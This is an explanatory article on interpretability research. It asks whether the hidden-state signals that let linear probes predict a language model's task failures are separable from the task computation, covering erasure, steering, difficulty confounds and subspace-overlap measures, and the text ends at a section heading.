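# Can the signals that predict a language model's failures be separated from the computation that does the task?

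## What would it mean for a failure signal to be separate from the task computation?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it runs, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, and these numbers encode much more than the next word. A simple classifier given only these numbers can often predict, well above chance, that the model's answer is wrong. Here, "wrong" means failing at a task of any kind, such as miscalculating a sum or writing code that does not pass its tests. It does not include deception or misuse.

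It is much less clear what such a classifier detects. Perhaps the network keeps something like an error flag, separate from the numbers it uses to work out its answers. Or perhaps the classifier is measuring the task computation itself, and detects weak intermediate results that tend to lead to wrong answers. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants a warning, but it matters to someone who hopes to correct wrong answers by changing the signal, because without a separate flag, any change to the signal also changes the task computation.

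The question grew out of attempts to detect truth from the internals of language models. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, trained a small neural network on the internal numbers of two models to tell true statements from false ones. It averaged 71% to 83% accuracy on topics absent from its training, depending on the model, and they proposed using it to flag or delete false statements. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, pushed a model's internal numbers in a "truthful" direction while it generated text. This raised the model Alpaca's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Reasoning has been harder to improve this way. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle and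 could predict from its internals whether it would reach a correct answer, but they found no direction that consistently improved its reasoning.

### States, directions and probes

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the dominant architecture for language models. A transformer's *hidden state*, or activation, is the vector h that it holds at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model common in these experiments, h has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next essentially as

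h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the state at each token separately. The running vector is called the *residual stream*. All the layers share it, so any information it holds about a failure is stored in the same 4,096 numbers as the information used for the task.

A *direction* is a unit vector v in that space, and a state's value on it is the dot product v·h. Much of the field relies on the idea that concepts correspond to directions, which Barez and colleagues treat as an approximation that holds in some settings. They also discuss the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions. If that is right, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so a slight overlap between two of them is not evidence that they are related.

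A *probe* is a classifier, usually linear, that someone trains on hidden states to predict a label. To build one for failure, take states from many runs, mark each run as failed or correct, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

comes out near 1 on failed runs and near 0 on correct ones. The direction the probe reads is w scaled to length 1. A property that a probe can recover like this is *decodable*, whether or not the model makes any use of it.

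Accuracy can mislead as a score for probes because the two classes are rarely equal in size. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the label was whether a state from a run with written-out reasoning corrected the answer when transplanted into a run without it. Only 17% of the states from LLaMA 3.1 8B did, so a probe that always answered "no" would have been right 83% of the time. Researchers therefore report *AUROC*, which for a failure detector is the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success. Guessing and always answering "no" both score 0.5. The probes of Nwadike and colleagues reached about 0.94 by the end of the model's reasoning.

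One can also find a failure direction without training anything. The *contrast vector* is

c = (mean h over correct runs) − (mean h over failed runs),

usually scaled to length 1. It points from failure towards success, and it need not line up with the probe's w. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, computed both for three types of failure on medical exam questions. The vectors pointed in different directions and yet sorted the failures about equally well (51.2% and 51.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 33.3%). So nobody can speak of *the* failure direction without adding how they found it.

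Two interventions recur throughout this literature. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs, and *erasure* projects the direction out:

steering: h′ = h + αv

erasure: h′ = h − (v·h)v

After erasure, every state has the value 0 on v, so a probe that reads only v can no longer tell states apart. For another direction u, such as one required for the task, steering changes u·h by α(u·v), and erasure changes it by −(v·h)(u·v). Both changes are zero if u and v are perpendicular. This is why people hope to find perpendicular directions, although the argument assumes that the network responds only to the value on u.

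### Two worlds in which the same probe works

Suppose only two coordinates of the hidden state matter. The task coordinate, t, measures how strongly the network has worked out its answer. The other coordinate, e, can hold an error flag. Later layers use only t, and they can produce a correct answer only if t is above 1.5. The network answers correctly in 80 out of 100 runs.

In world A, every run has t = 2. Twenty runs fail because the network misread a number in the question, and on those runs an earlier layer has also set the flag e to 1. The misread number is stored elsewhere in the state and varies between runs, so it averages out. World B has no flag, so e is always 0, and the runs that fail are those in which t reaches at most 1.

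| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct run (t, e) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Failed run (t, e) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Contrast vector | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Probe for failure | sigmoid(10e − 5) | sigmoid(15 − 10t) |
| Its output on correct and failed runs | 0.007 and 0.993 | 0.007 and 0.993 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 |
| All states after erasure | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Right answers left, of 80 | 80 | 0 |

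The probe gives the same probabilities in both worlds, so testing its predictions can't distinguish them, but erasure can. In world A, erasure removes the flag, and the 80 right answers stay right while the 20 wrong ones stay wrong. In world B, it removes the quantity the answers depend on, so every answer is wrong.

Steering also has different effects in the two worlds. Adding the contrast vector to a failed run in world B raises t from 1 to 2, which corrects the answer. In world A, adding it clears the flag but leaves the number misread. A signal that is entangled with the task computation is dangerous to remove, but unlike a separate flag, it has some influence on the outcome.

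### Statistical, geometric and causal separation

"Separate" has at least three meanings in this setting, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

*Statistical* separation concerns whether the probe responds to failure itself or to something that merely accompanies it. Prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass, according to *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), though the paper's probe still had signal after length was controlled for. Task difficulty can also accompany failure, so *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) includes an AUROC within each task. Wording can matter too. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), a truth classifier trained only on affirmative sentences, as Azaria and Mitchell's was, does not generalize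 to negated ones.

The signal in World B passes the statistical test perfectly but is as entangled with the task computation as a signal can be, so passing the test does not show that a signal is separate. Being safe to erase is not enough either, because a probe that had learned only prompt length might be quite safe to erase and still would not be a failure signal.

*Geometric* separation means that the failure direction is nearly orthogonal to the task directions, so the cosine of the angle between them (u·v for unit vectors) is near 0. In the toy case, the cosine between the contrast vector and the task direction is 0 in world A and 1 in world B. The cosine distinguishes the two worlds, but computing it requires a labelled task direction, which real models don't come with.

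Even with the label, perpendicular directions can interfere, because transformers use layer normalisation to rescale the hidden state before each layer processes it. In world A, steering the correct state (2, 0) by 2 along the flag direction gives (2, 2). The task coordinate is still 2, but the state's length has grown from 2 to 2.83, so after rescaling to length 1 the task coordinate is 0.71, compared with 1 without steering. Liu cites a proof by Wollschläger and colleagues that orthogonality does not guarantee independence under intervention.

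Overlapping directions also don't have to interfere. Suppose the network writes its result along u = (1, 0) and later layers read it with the vector r = (0.8, −0.6). The direction v = (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with u, but r·v = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so steering along v or erasing it does not change the answer. The effect of changing a direction depends on its angle to the vector that later layers read with, and the probe's weights contain no information about that angle.

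Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in a real model in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B when the prompt told the model to answer falsely, and split the hidden state into thousands of learned features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False choice was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing equally large sets of features that only the probe weighted flipped about 6%.

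*Causal* separation means that the failure direction and the task computation can each be changed without affecting the other. They are entangled if changing the failure direction always changes the task computation too. Causal separation is the sense that matters for correcting failures, and only an intervention can test it, although interventions can also mislead.

A harmless erasure may only mean that the experimenter erased the wrong thing. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how ordinary fitting leads there. They studied linear probes for a numerical target, where the weight on each principal direction of the data (the uncorrelated axes along which the states vary) works out as

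weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n),

with n the number of samples and λ the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Put λ at 0. A lively direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. A nearly silent one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 gets a weight of 10, although its correlation with the target is a fifth as strong. Set λ/n to 0.1 and the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

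In a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues tested, the unregularised probe decoded best, but it lay at 89.8° to the subspace they had found by optimising for the effect of interventions. In Llama-2-7B, where the target was a person's year of birth, swapping the probe's component between two people brought the output no closer to its target than doing nothing. Neither target was failure, but a failure probe could have the same problem. Suppose that t in world B varies from run to run, so that no linear fit on t matches the failure label exactly. Add a third coordinate that later layers ignore, that stays close to 0, and that is uncorrelated with t but weakly correlated with failure. An unregularised probe could then put most of its weight on the third coordinate. Erasing the probe's direction would barely affect task performance, and we would mistake world B for world A.

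It also helps to identify what the network uses instead. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* for tiny models that predict the closing brackets in nested sequences. In the harder versions of the task, nesting depth was decodable, but erasing the depth directions did not lower accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its opening partner, lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points. This is close to world A, with depth in place of the flag. However, further interventions showed that the depth and distance signals play some part in computing where the attention goes.

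A harmful erasure is also ambiguous, because the network may have a flag that points partly along the task coordinate. Suppose the failures come from misread numbers, as in world A, but the flag shifts those runs from (2, 0) to (1.4, 0.8). The contrast vector is then (0.6, −0.8). Erasing it sends every state to (1.28, 0.96), below the threshold of 1.5, so all 80 right answers are lost, as in world B. Erasing only the second coordinate would have lost none, and a probe on that coordinate detects every failure. A signal is therefore separable if *some* direction predicts failure and can be interfered with without harming the task, and one harmful erasure can't rule that out. Steering would not help in this mixed world either, because the number would still be misread.

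Liu reports that combination in Llama-3.1-8B, where erasing a failure direction reduced accuracy and steering along failure directions brought no reliable gain. These results don't establish that the model has a flag that overlaps with its reasoning. The spread of states within each class was two to four times the gap between the class averages, so a fixed steering vector could fail to correct most runs even in a model built like world B. Liu accepts that the erasure result would fit equally well if correct reasoning needs that direction.

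## What do probes that predict failure actually read?

A probe can predict failure well without picking up anything about the run that fails. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, a study of AI agents (language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor), gives a real example. One agent attempted two programming tasks from the Django software project ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second only once. Now imagine a predictor that never sees a run and gives every attempt the failure rate of its task, 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Ten runs failed and ten succeeded, so AUROC compares 100 pairs:

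| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second task | First task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| First task | Second task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Either task | The same task | 9 + 9 = 18 | 9 |

Pairs from the same task are tied and count as half, so the AUROC is 90/100 = 0.9. Within either task, the AUROC is 0.5 because all ten attempts have the same score.

The first figure is the *pooled* AUROC and the second is the *within-task* (or within-question) AUROC. They are related by

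pooled = w × within + (1 − w) × across,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and "across" is the AUROC on all the other pairs. In the example, w is 0.18. With 100 tasks, half of them like the first and half like the second, it would be 0.0036, and in the study's main datasets it was never above 0.0007. A pooled score therefore hardly depends on whether a probe can tell a failing run from a successful run at the same task. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that w is exactly 0 when there is only one attempt per question, which is the standard design in research on reasoning probes.

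If a direction encodes only the difficulty of the question, erasing it would show how the model uses its estimate of difficulty, but not whether the model has a separate signal for its own errors.

### Difficulty

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* looks for what hidden states reveal beyond difficulty. It uses recorded runs of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each of which attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. The tasks come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The study replays the exact tokens of each run through the model that produced them, stops after 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the agent's turns, and takes the hidden state of the last token at four depths. It then fits linear probes, with no task in both the training and the test data, and compares failures with successes at the same task. This comparison was possible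 for 142 tasks with Laguna and 174 with Qwen.

The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one combination of layer and turn remained significant after correction for multiple tests, with an AUROC of 0.551 in Qwen.

A broken set-up would also give scores near 0.5, so the researchers ran controls. A feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.000, while random noise and shuffled labels scored close to 0.5. The hidden states did predict the length of the run (R² up to 0.98) and the task's software project (AUROC up to 1.00). In pooled AUROC, a baseline using just three measures of how long Laguna's run had been so far beat the best probe on 2,048-dimensional states at every checkpoint, by 0.029 to 0.093. Within tasks, the same baseline scored 0.502 to 0.503.

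These results don't rule out a weak signal. With 142 tasks, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a within-task AUROC of about 0.554, so it could easily have missed one of 0.53. More information also seems to appear later in a run. In runs of Llama-3 models that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC of predictions from observable behaviour, rather than hidden states, rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures were also easier to predict in weaker models. Across 17 models in another dataset, the weakest reached 0.832 and the two strongest 0.444 and 0.490. In replays of recorded runs under two fixed token budgets, stopping runs early began to help only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

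Bulut found much the same in mathematical reasoning. An earlier paper had reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. Bulut rebuilt the probe on public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the within-problem AUROC was 0.496. Predicting each attempt from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, which contains no information about the attempt itself, gave an AUROC of 0.981 on the data behind the pooled figure. The probe's pooled AUROC also fell as the model wrote more, to about 0.55 by the 32nd token. Bulut's explanation is that early hidden states retain information about the question, which fades as the model writes.

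Bulut then trained a probe after subtracting each problem's average state, so that it could only learn from differences between attempts at the same problem. It scored 0.490 at the fourth token, 0.556 at the 32nd and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. When Bulut fitted probes to single problems, three of the 22 had a strong signal, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 from the fourth token. Failures were rare on all three, and on two the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. So information about the individual attempt exists, but the original probe hadn't used any of it.

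Other results are more favourable to probes. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe ranked correct answers above wrong answers to the same question much more often than chance, though on every dataset it did less well than when ranking answers across all questions. Counting how often the model gave each answer in ten attempts worked about as well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of same-question pairs. However, in one set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion sooner in 185. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs and 52% of the rest, so it may have been detecting how soon an answer states its conclusion. Comparing runs on the same question controls for difficulty, but not for other differences between the runs.

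### Format and length

Many probing datasets combine several benchmarks, and a probe may recognise which benchmark a question comes from. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation of some observations). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

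A probe for the source benchmark was also 100% accurate. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so the two labels grouped the examples identically. Sahoo and colleagues used linear regression to remove the parts of the hidden states that were predictable from the source, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

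This test can't establish the paper's conclusion that format accounts for the whole separation. Source and reasoning type coincide perfectly, so removing the source also removes any linear trace of reasoning type the model might have. But the result does mean that the original 100% is not evidence that the model represents types of reasoning.

The team also steered the model along the difference between the mean states of two types. This scored 40.0% on their measure of recovered accuracy, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same strength (p = 0.286). By their formula, that p-value means five of the 20 random directions did at least as well. When they pushed the model towards two types at once, its output became incoherent every time, as it did with pairs of random directions. Without the random directions for comparison, they might have attributed to the type vectors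 effects that any push of that size can have.

These probes predicted reasoning type rather than failure, but a failure probe trained on several benchmarks could also rely on which benchmark a question came from. Qwen3-14B answered 73.2% of the deductive questions correctly, 93.6% of the inductive ones and 91.2% of the abductive ones. These figures imply that a detector using only the source of each question would predict wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.69.

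Probes can also use length as a shortcut. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), simple statistics of answer length often detect hallucinations (fluent but false answers) at least as well as more sophisticated methods, because hallucinated answers tend to be longer and more variable in length. Prompt length matters less. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, removing it from the hidden states lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.842. But removing prompt length leaves other signs of a hard problem in place.

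### Recall of stored facts

Hidden states may not encode correctness itself. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts correctness with refusal. Refusing to answer is a decision the model makes, so its hidden state must encode that decision. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. In the paper's experiments, hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than the strongest baseline that used only features of the prompt, and 2.5 points worse on the most obscure questions.

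Probes for factual errors may instead detect whether the model is recalling something it learned in training. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by giving 12,293 factual prompts to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They blocked attention from the tokens that name the subject, such as a person, and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, meaning that it came from something the model had learned about the subject. For example, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because his name often appears near that city's. If the change was smaller, they called the error *unassociated*, as when a model has learned nothing about an obscure person and gives a plausible city.

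They then trained separate detectors to tell each group from correct answers. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token hidden state, LLaMA | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Last-token hidden state, Mistral | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer, LLaMA | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject, LLaMA | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The predictor in the last row uses only the number of times people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. It has no information about the model's processing, but it does nearly as well as the probe on unassociated errors. Difficulty and recall are hard to tell apart here because models tend to know less about obscure subjects.

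Associated errors are the harder case. In terms of the two worlds described earlier, they resemble failed runs with t = 2 and e = 0, where the model retrieves its answer as strongly as in a correct run and nothing marks the answer as wrong. The similarity is partly built in, since Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their reliance on the subject. But they also corrupted the hidden states at the subject tokens and at the last token, which they had not used for labelling, and these mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers.

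An AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, so the probe may detect more than recall. But the table undermines any single score for "detecting errors". Unassociated errors made up 84% of LLaMA's errors, so a test on all errors would mostly measure performance on the ones that are easy to detect. Their share was only about 70% among the most popular subjects.

The overlap also made it harder to train the model to decline such questions. LLaMA refused 82% of new unassociated errors after training on errors of that kind, but only 33% when both training and testing used associated errors.

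### Wording

The text in a dataset can reveal the label. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) evaluated 22 methods of detecting hallucinations on six datasets. In four of them, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. On those four, a score that only compares the wording of the two answers reached AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.98 and explained 81% of the variation in the detectors' scores. This shows how much a detector could gain from the text alone, though the wording score can't serve as a detector itself because it needs the correct answer.

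On the other two datasets, models wrote their answers freely and the wording score was at chance. Two supervised probes, including Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, still reached about 0.91 on one of them, HaluBench. So wording can't account for everything that probes detect, although 0.91 is a pooled figure and may partly reflect difficulty. On the other, RAGTruth, where the answer has to agree with documents in the prompt, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

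Text can also contain an error that doesn't lead to failure. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected deliberately inserted errors with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.994 in three models. But the same probes did no better than about chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.53, at predicting which of those errors would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one.

A probe may also pick up the wording of the model's reply. When a model is asked whether a proposed answer is correct, its hidden state just before it replies may contain both its judgement of the answer and the word it is about to write. Under an ordinary yes/no question, the two always go together. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing the question. Its probe direction was the contrast vector between correct and incorrect answers, computed on standardised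 states. The probe's AUROC was 0.815 when the question was "Is the proposed answer correct?" and fell to 0.650 when "incorrect" replaced "correct".

To repair the probe, they recorded hidden states for the same input under different instructions and subtracted one from the other. The input is identical, so the difference reflects the instruction. They collected these differences over many inputs, found the few directions that account for most of the variation in them (usually about eight), and put those directions into the columns of a matrix E. The columns span what they call the *expression subspace*. Then they removed it from the probe:

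w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the erasure formula from earlier, applied to the probe's weights, so the model itself runs as before.

For example, suppose the first coordinate of the state holds the judgement and the second holds the next word, with 1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". Under the ordinary question, a correct answer gives (1, 1) and an incorrect one gives (−1, −1). Under the negated question, they give (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe w = (0.6, 0.8) scores the correct answer higher under the ordinary question, 1.4 against −1.4, but lower under the negated one, −0.2 against 0.2. The difference between the two instructions always lies along (0, 1), so E is that direction, and removing it from w leaves w′ = (0.6, 0). The correct answer now scores 0.6 and the incorrect one −0.6 under both questions.

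The team found a similar recovery in real models on instructions they had not used to estimate E. The last column is for probes they trained directly on the instruction in question.

| Judgement and instruction | Original probe | After removing E | Trained on the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
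| Entailment, negated question | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety, negated question | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

(Entailment means that one statement follows from another.) Removing a random subspace of the same size did not restore the probe's performance, nor did removing the directions along which the states vary most. The problem also arises late in the network. Halfway through the layers, the original probe scored between 0.78 and 0.79 on correctness under the ordinary question, the negated one and the instruction in which "No" means correct. At nine tenths of the depth, it scored 0.813 under the ordinary question but about 0.64 under the other two. Reading an earlier layer would therefore avoid much of the problem.

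After the expression subspace is removed, the remaining signal looks more like an evaluation the model makes when asked than a trace of how it found the answer. A probe on the state before the model reads the question about correctness has an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.812 for a probe on the state after it. A probe trained on a model's judgements of its own answers works almost as well on that model's judgements of another model's answers. Steering along the original w also shifts the reply towards "correct", while random directions barely shift it. But Jang and colleagues' experiments don't separate judging from solving, only from expressing. Question difficulty may also contribute to these scores, because each model judged only one of its own answers to each question.

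### Tests for a failure probe

Doubts about what probes learn are older than failure probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether probes for parts of speech had found grammar in a language model's states or had learned the task from their own training data. They proposed a *control task*, in which every word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. The model's knowledge of grammar is no help here, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. They define

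selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy on the real task was no worse, but it is much weaker evidence about the model.

For failure, the equivalent control task gives each question a random label that all of its runs share. A high score would mean the probe can recognise individual questions. This works only if the same questions appear in the training and test data, since no probe can predict a random label for a new question. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks may be trivial, because a lookup table with no learned parameters solves them for every word in the training data. Low selectivity therefore shows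 only that a probe could have memorised its task.

*Splitting the data by question* stops a probe from relying on memorised questions, but the probe can still predict failure by estimating how hard a new question is. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, a predictor given only the bug report's text and the software project's name reached pooled AUROCs of about 0.60 and 0.62 on tasks it had never seen.

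Researchers can *shuffle the labels* across all runs or within each task. Shuffling across all runs breaks every link between states and outcomes, so a score above 0.5 points to a fault in the set-up. Shuffling within each task keeps the task's failure rate and breaks only the link between states and outcomes for individual runs. In the Django example, the pooled AUROC stays at exactly 0.9 after shuffling within tasks, which shows that the predictor had no information about individual runs.

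Comparing right and wrong runs on the same question is the most direct test, but it needs many attempts per question and excludes questions that the model always or never gets right. The runs must also come from the same model. Some agents are better than others, so *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) still reports an AUROC of 0.715 when it treats every task as equally difficult.

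The averaging method also affects the result. The agent researchers weighted each task by its number of failure–success pairs, so a task with five failures in ten runs has a weight of 25, and a task with one failure in ten has a weight of 9. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives every question the same weight. Equal weighting would increase the apparent size of a signal like the one in Bulut's three problems with rare failures.

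Even the difficulty baseline can be misleading if we estimate an attempt's chance of success from the other attempts at the same question. If five out of ten attempts succeeded, a successful attempt has four successes among the other nine, and a failed one has five. The estimate therefore gives every failed attempt a higher chance of success than every successful one, so its within-question AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5.

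When there is only one attempt per question, the best available test is whether hidden states improve on a predictor that uses the question alone. Bulut ran a preplanned test of this kind, using summaries of entropy and hidden states over the first 512 tokens. Adding them raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, but the confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, which is compatible with no gain and with a fairly large one.

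The remaining test is to compare the probe with a *baseline that uses only the text*, including any reasoning the model wrote. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of their wording score. A probe that only matches such a baseline might still read something internal, but its score is no evidence that it does.

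## How is the overlap between two directions measured?

Once a probe has passed tests like these, we can measure how close its direction lies to the directions the task uses. Each of the several measures of closeness needs a baseline, because two unrelated directions rarely score exactly zero. Liu reports the fullest set of measurements for failure. He sorted Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to medical exam questions into knowledge errors, broken chains of reasoning and "overthinking" (failures on questions that the model gets right in at least six of ten attempts), then compared the contrast vectors of the three types.

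### Cosine similarity

The simplest measure is the cosine, u·v for unit vectors, which ranges from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones. For two random directions in d dimensions, the cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.2 is nearly 13 standard deviations above the average for random directions.

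This baseline assumes that a direction is equally likely to point anywhere, which isn't true of directions estimated from data, because hidden states vary much more along some axes than others. In Liu's data, 50 principal components held over 95% of the variance of the standardised states. If the noise in two estimated directions were spread evenly over 50 axes and absent from the rest, the standard deviation of their cosine would be 1/√50, or 0.14, and a cosine of 0.2 would be unremarkable.

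The number of dimensions matters even more when researchers project directions into a small subspace before comparing them. Liu computed the overthinking direction on medical questions and again on science and engineering questions. The cosine between the two was 0.44 in the full space, 0.87 within the top three principal components, and 0.97 within ten. In three dimensions, a random cosine is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so it exceeds 0.87 about 6.5% of the time. The 0.97 is much better evidence of a shared direction, since random cosines in ten dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.32.

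Contrast vectors that share an average can have a positive cosine even when the averages they are built from are at right angles to each other. Suppose the average correct run is at (1, 0, 0) and the averages for two types of failure are at (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The contrast vectors, before scaling, are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), and their cosine is 0.5 because both point towards the same correct runs. In Liu's formula, all three failure types share one correct average, so 0.5 is a more sensible baseline for their cosines than 0.

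A direction can also change with the conditions of measurement. Liu computed the correct-minus-failed vector at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.8 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). The cosine between the two vectors was only 0.41 at the layers where classification worked best. Sampling error can't explain this, because a vector from a much smaller sample at 0.8 had a cosine above 0.99 with the full-sample vector. Contrast vectors from the end of the prompt had cosines of 0.01 to 0.17 with those from the end of the answer.

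### Principal angles and subspace overlap

If a signal occupies several dimensions, we need to compare subspaces. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) set out the standard method in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. We pick one unit vector from each subspace so that their dot product is as large as possible. That product is the cosine of the first *principal angle*. We then pick another pair in the same way, each perpendicular to the vectors already chosen from its subspace, and continue until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. In practice, we put perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace into the columns of a matrix, U for one subspace and V for the other. The cosines are the singular values of UᵀV.

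*Subspace overlap* is the mean squared cosine of the principal angles:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ)/k

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) uses this measure to compare the subspaces associated with different behaviours. The measure is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. When the subspaces differ in size, k is the dimension of the smaller one.

The average squared cosine of the principal angles may not show how much of the failure subspace is perpendicular to the task subspace. Suppose both subspaces have four dimensions. If they share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, the overlap is 0.25, and three of the four failure dimensions are perpendicular to the entire task subspace. If all four principal angles are 60°, the overlap is also 0.25, but no failure direction is perpendicular to the task subspace. The individual angles distinguish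 these cases, so they are worth reporting alongside the average.

Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d, because a random unit vector has on average 1/d of its squared length along each axis. *Flag Varieties* (2026) checked this on GPT-2 small, where each attention head has a 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional state, so the expected overlap is 64/768 = 0.083. An untrained copy of the network had exactly this overlap, and the trained network had a higher overlap in every layer.

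So the overlap in a trained model can easily exceed the random baseline. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared four-dimensional subspaces for a model's persona across medicine, code, finance and sports. Their average overlap was 0.513, about 657 times the random baseline of 4/5120. Subspaces for writing style overlapped by 0.801 and those for topic by 0.455. Since all three figures are far above the random baseline, only the comparison with style and topic shows whether the persona overlap is unusual.

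Some papers report the angles themselves. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives a random baseline of about 88.7° for small subspaces in roughly 4,000 dimensions. Angles can make overlap seem smaller than it is. For example, a cosine of 0.2 corresponds to 78°.

A near-zero overlap is only informative if chance would have produced a larger one. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences from five independent hidden processes. Each process takes two dimensions to represent, and the networks learned to represent the processes in perpendicular subspaces. The hidden state had 120 dimensions, in which two random planes overlap by 2/120, or 0.017, on average. But training had concentrated nearly all the variation in about ten dimensions, where the average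 overlap is 0.2. Chance is therefore a much less plausible explanation for the perpendicular subspaces than it would be if the variation were spread across all 120 dimensions.

### Why the coordinate system matters

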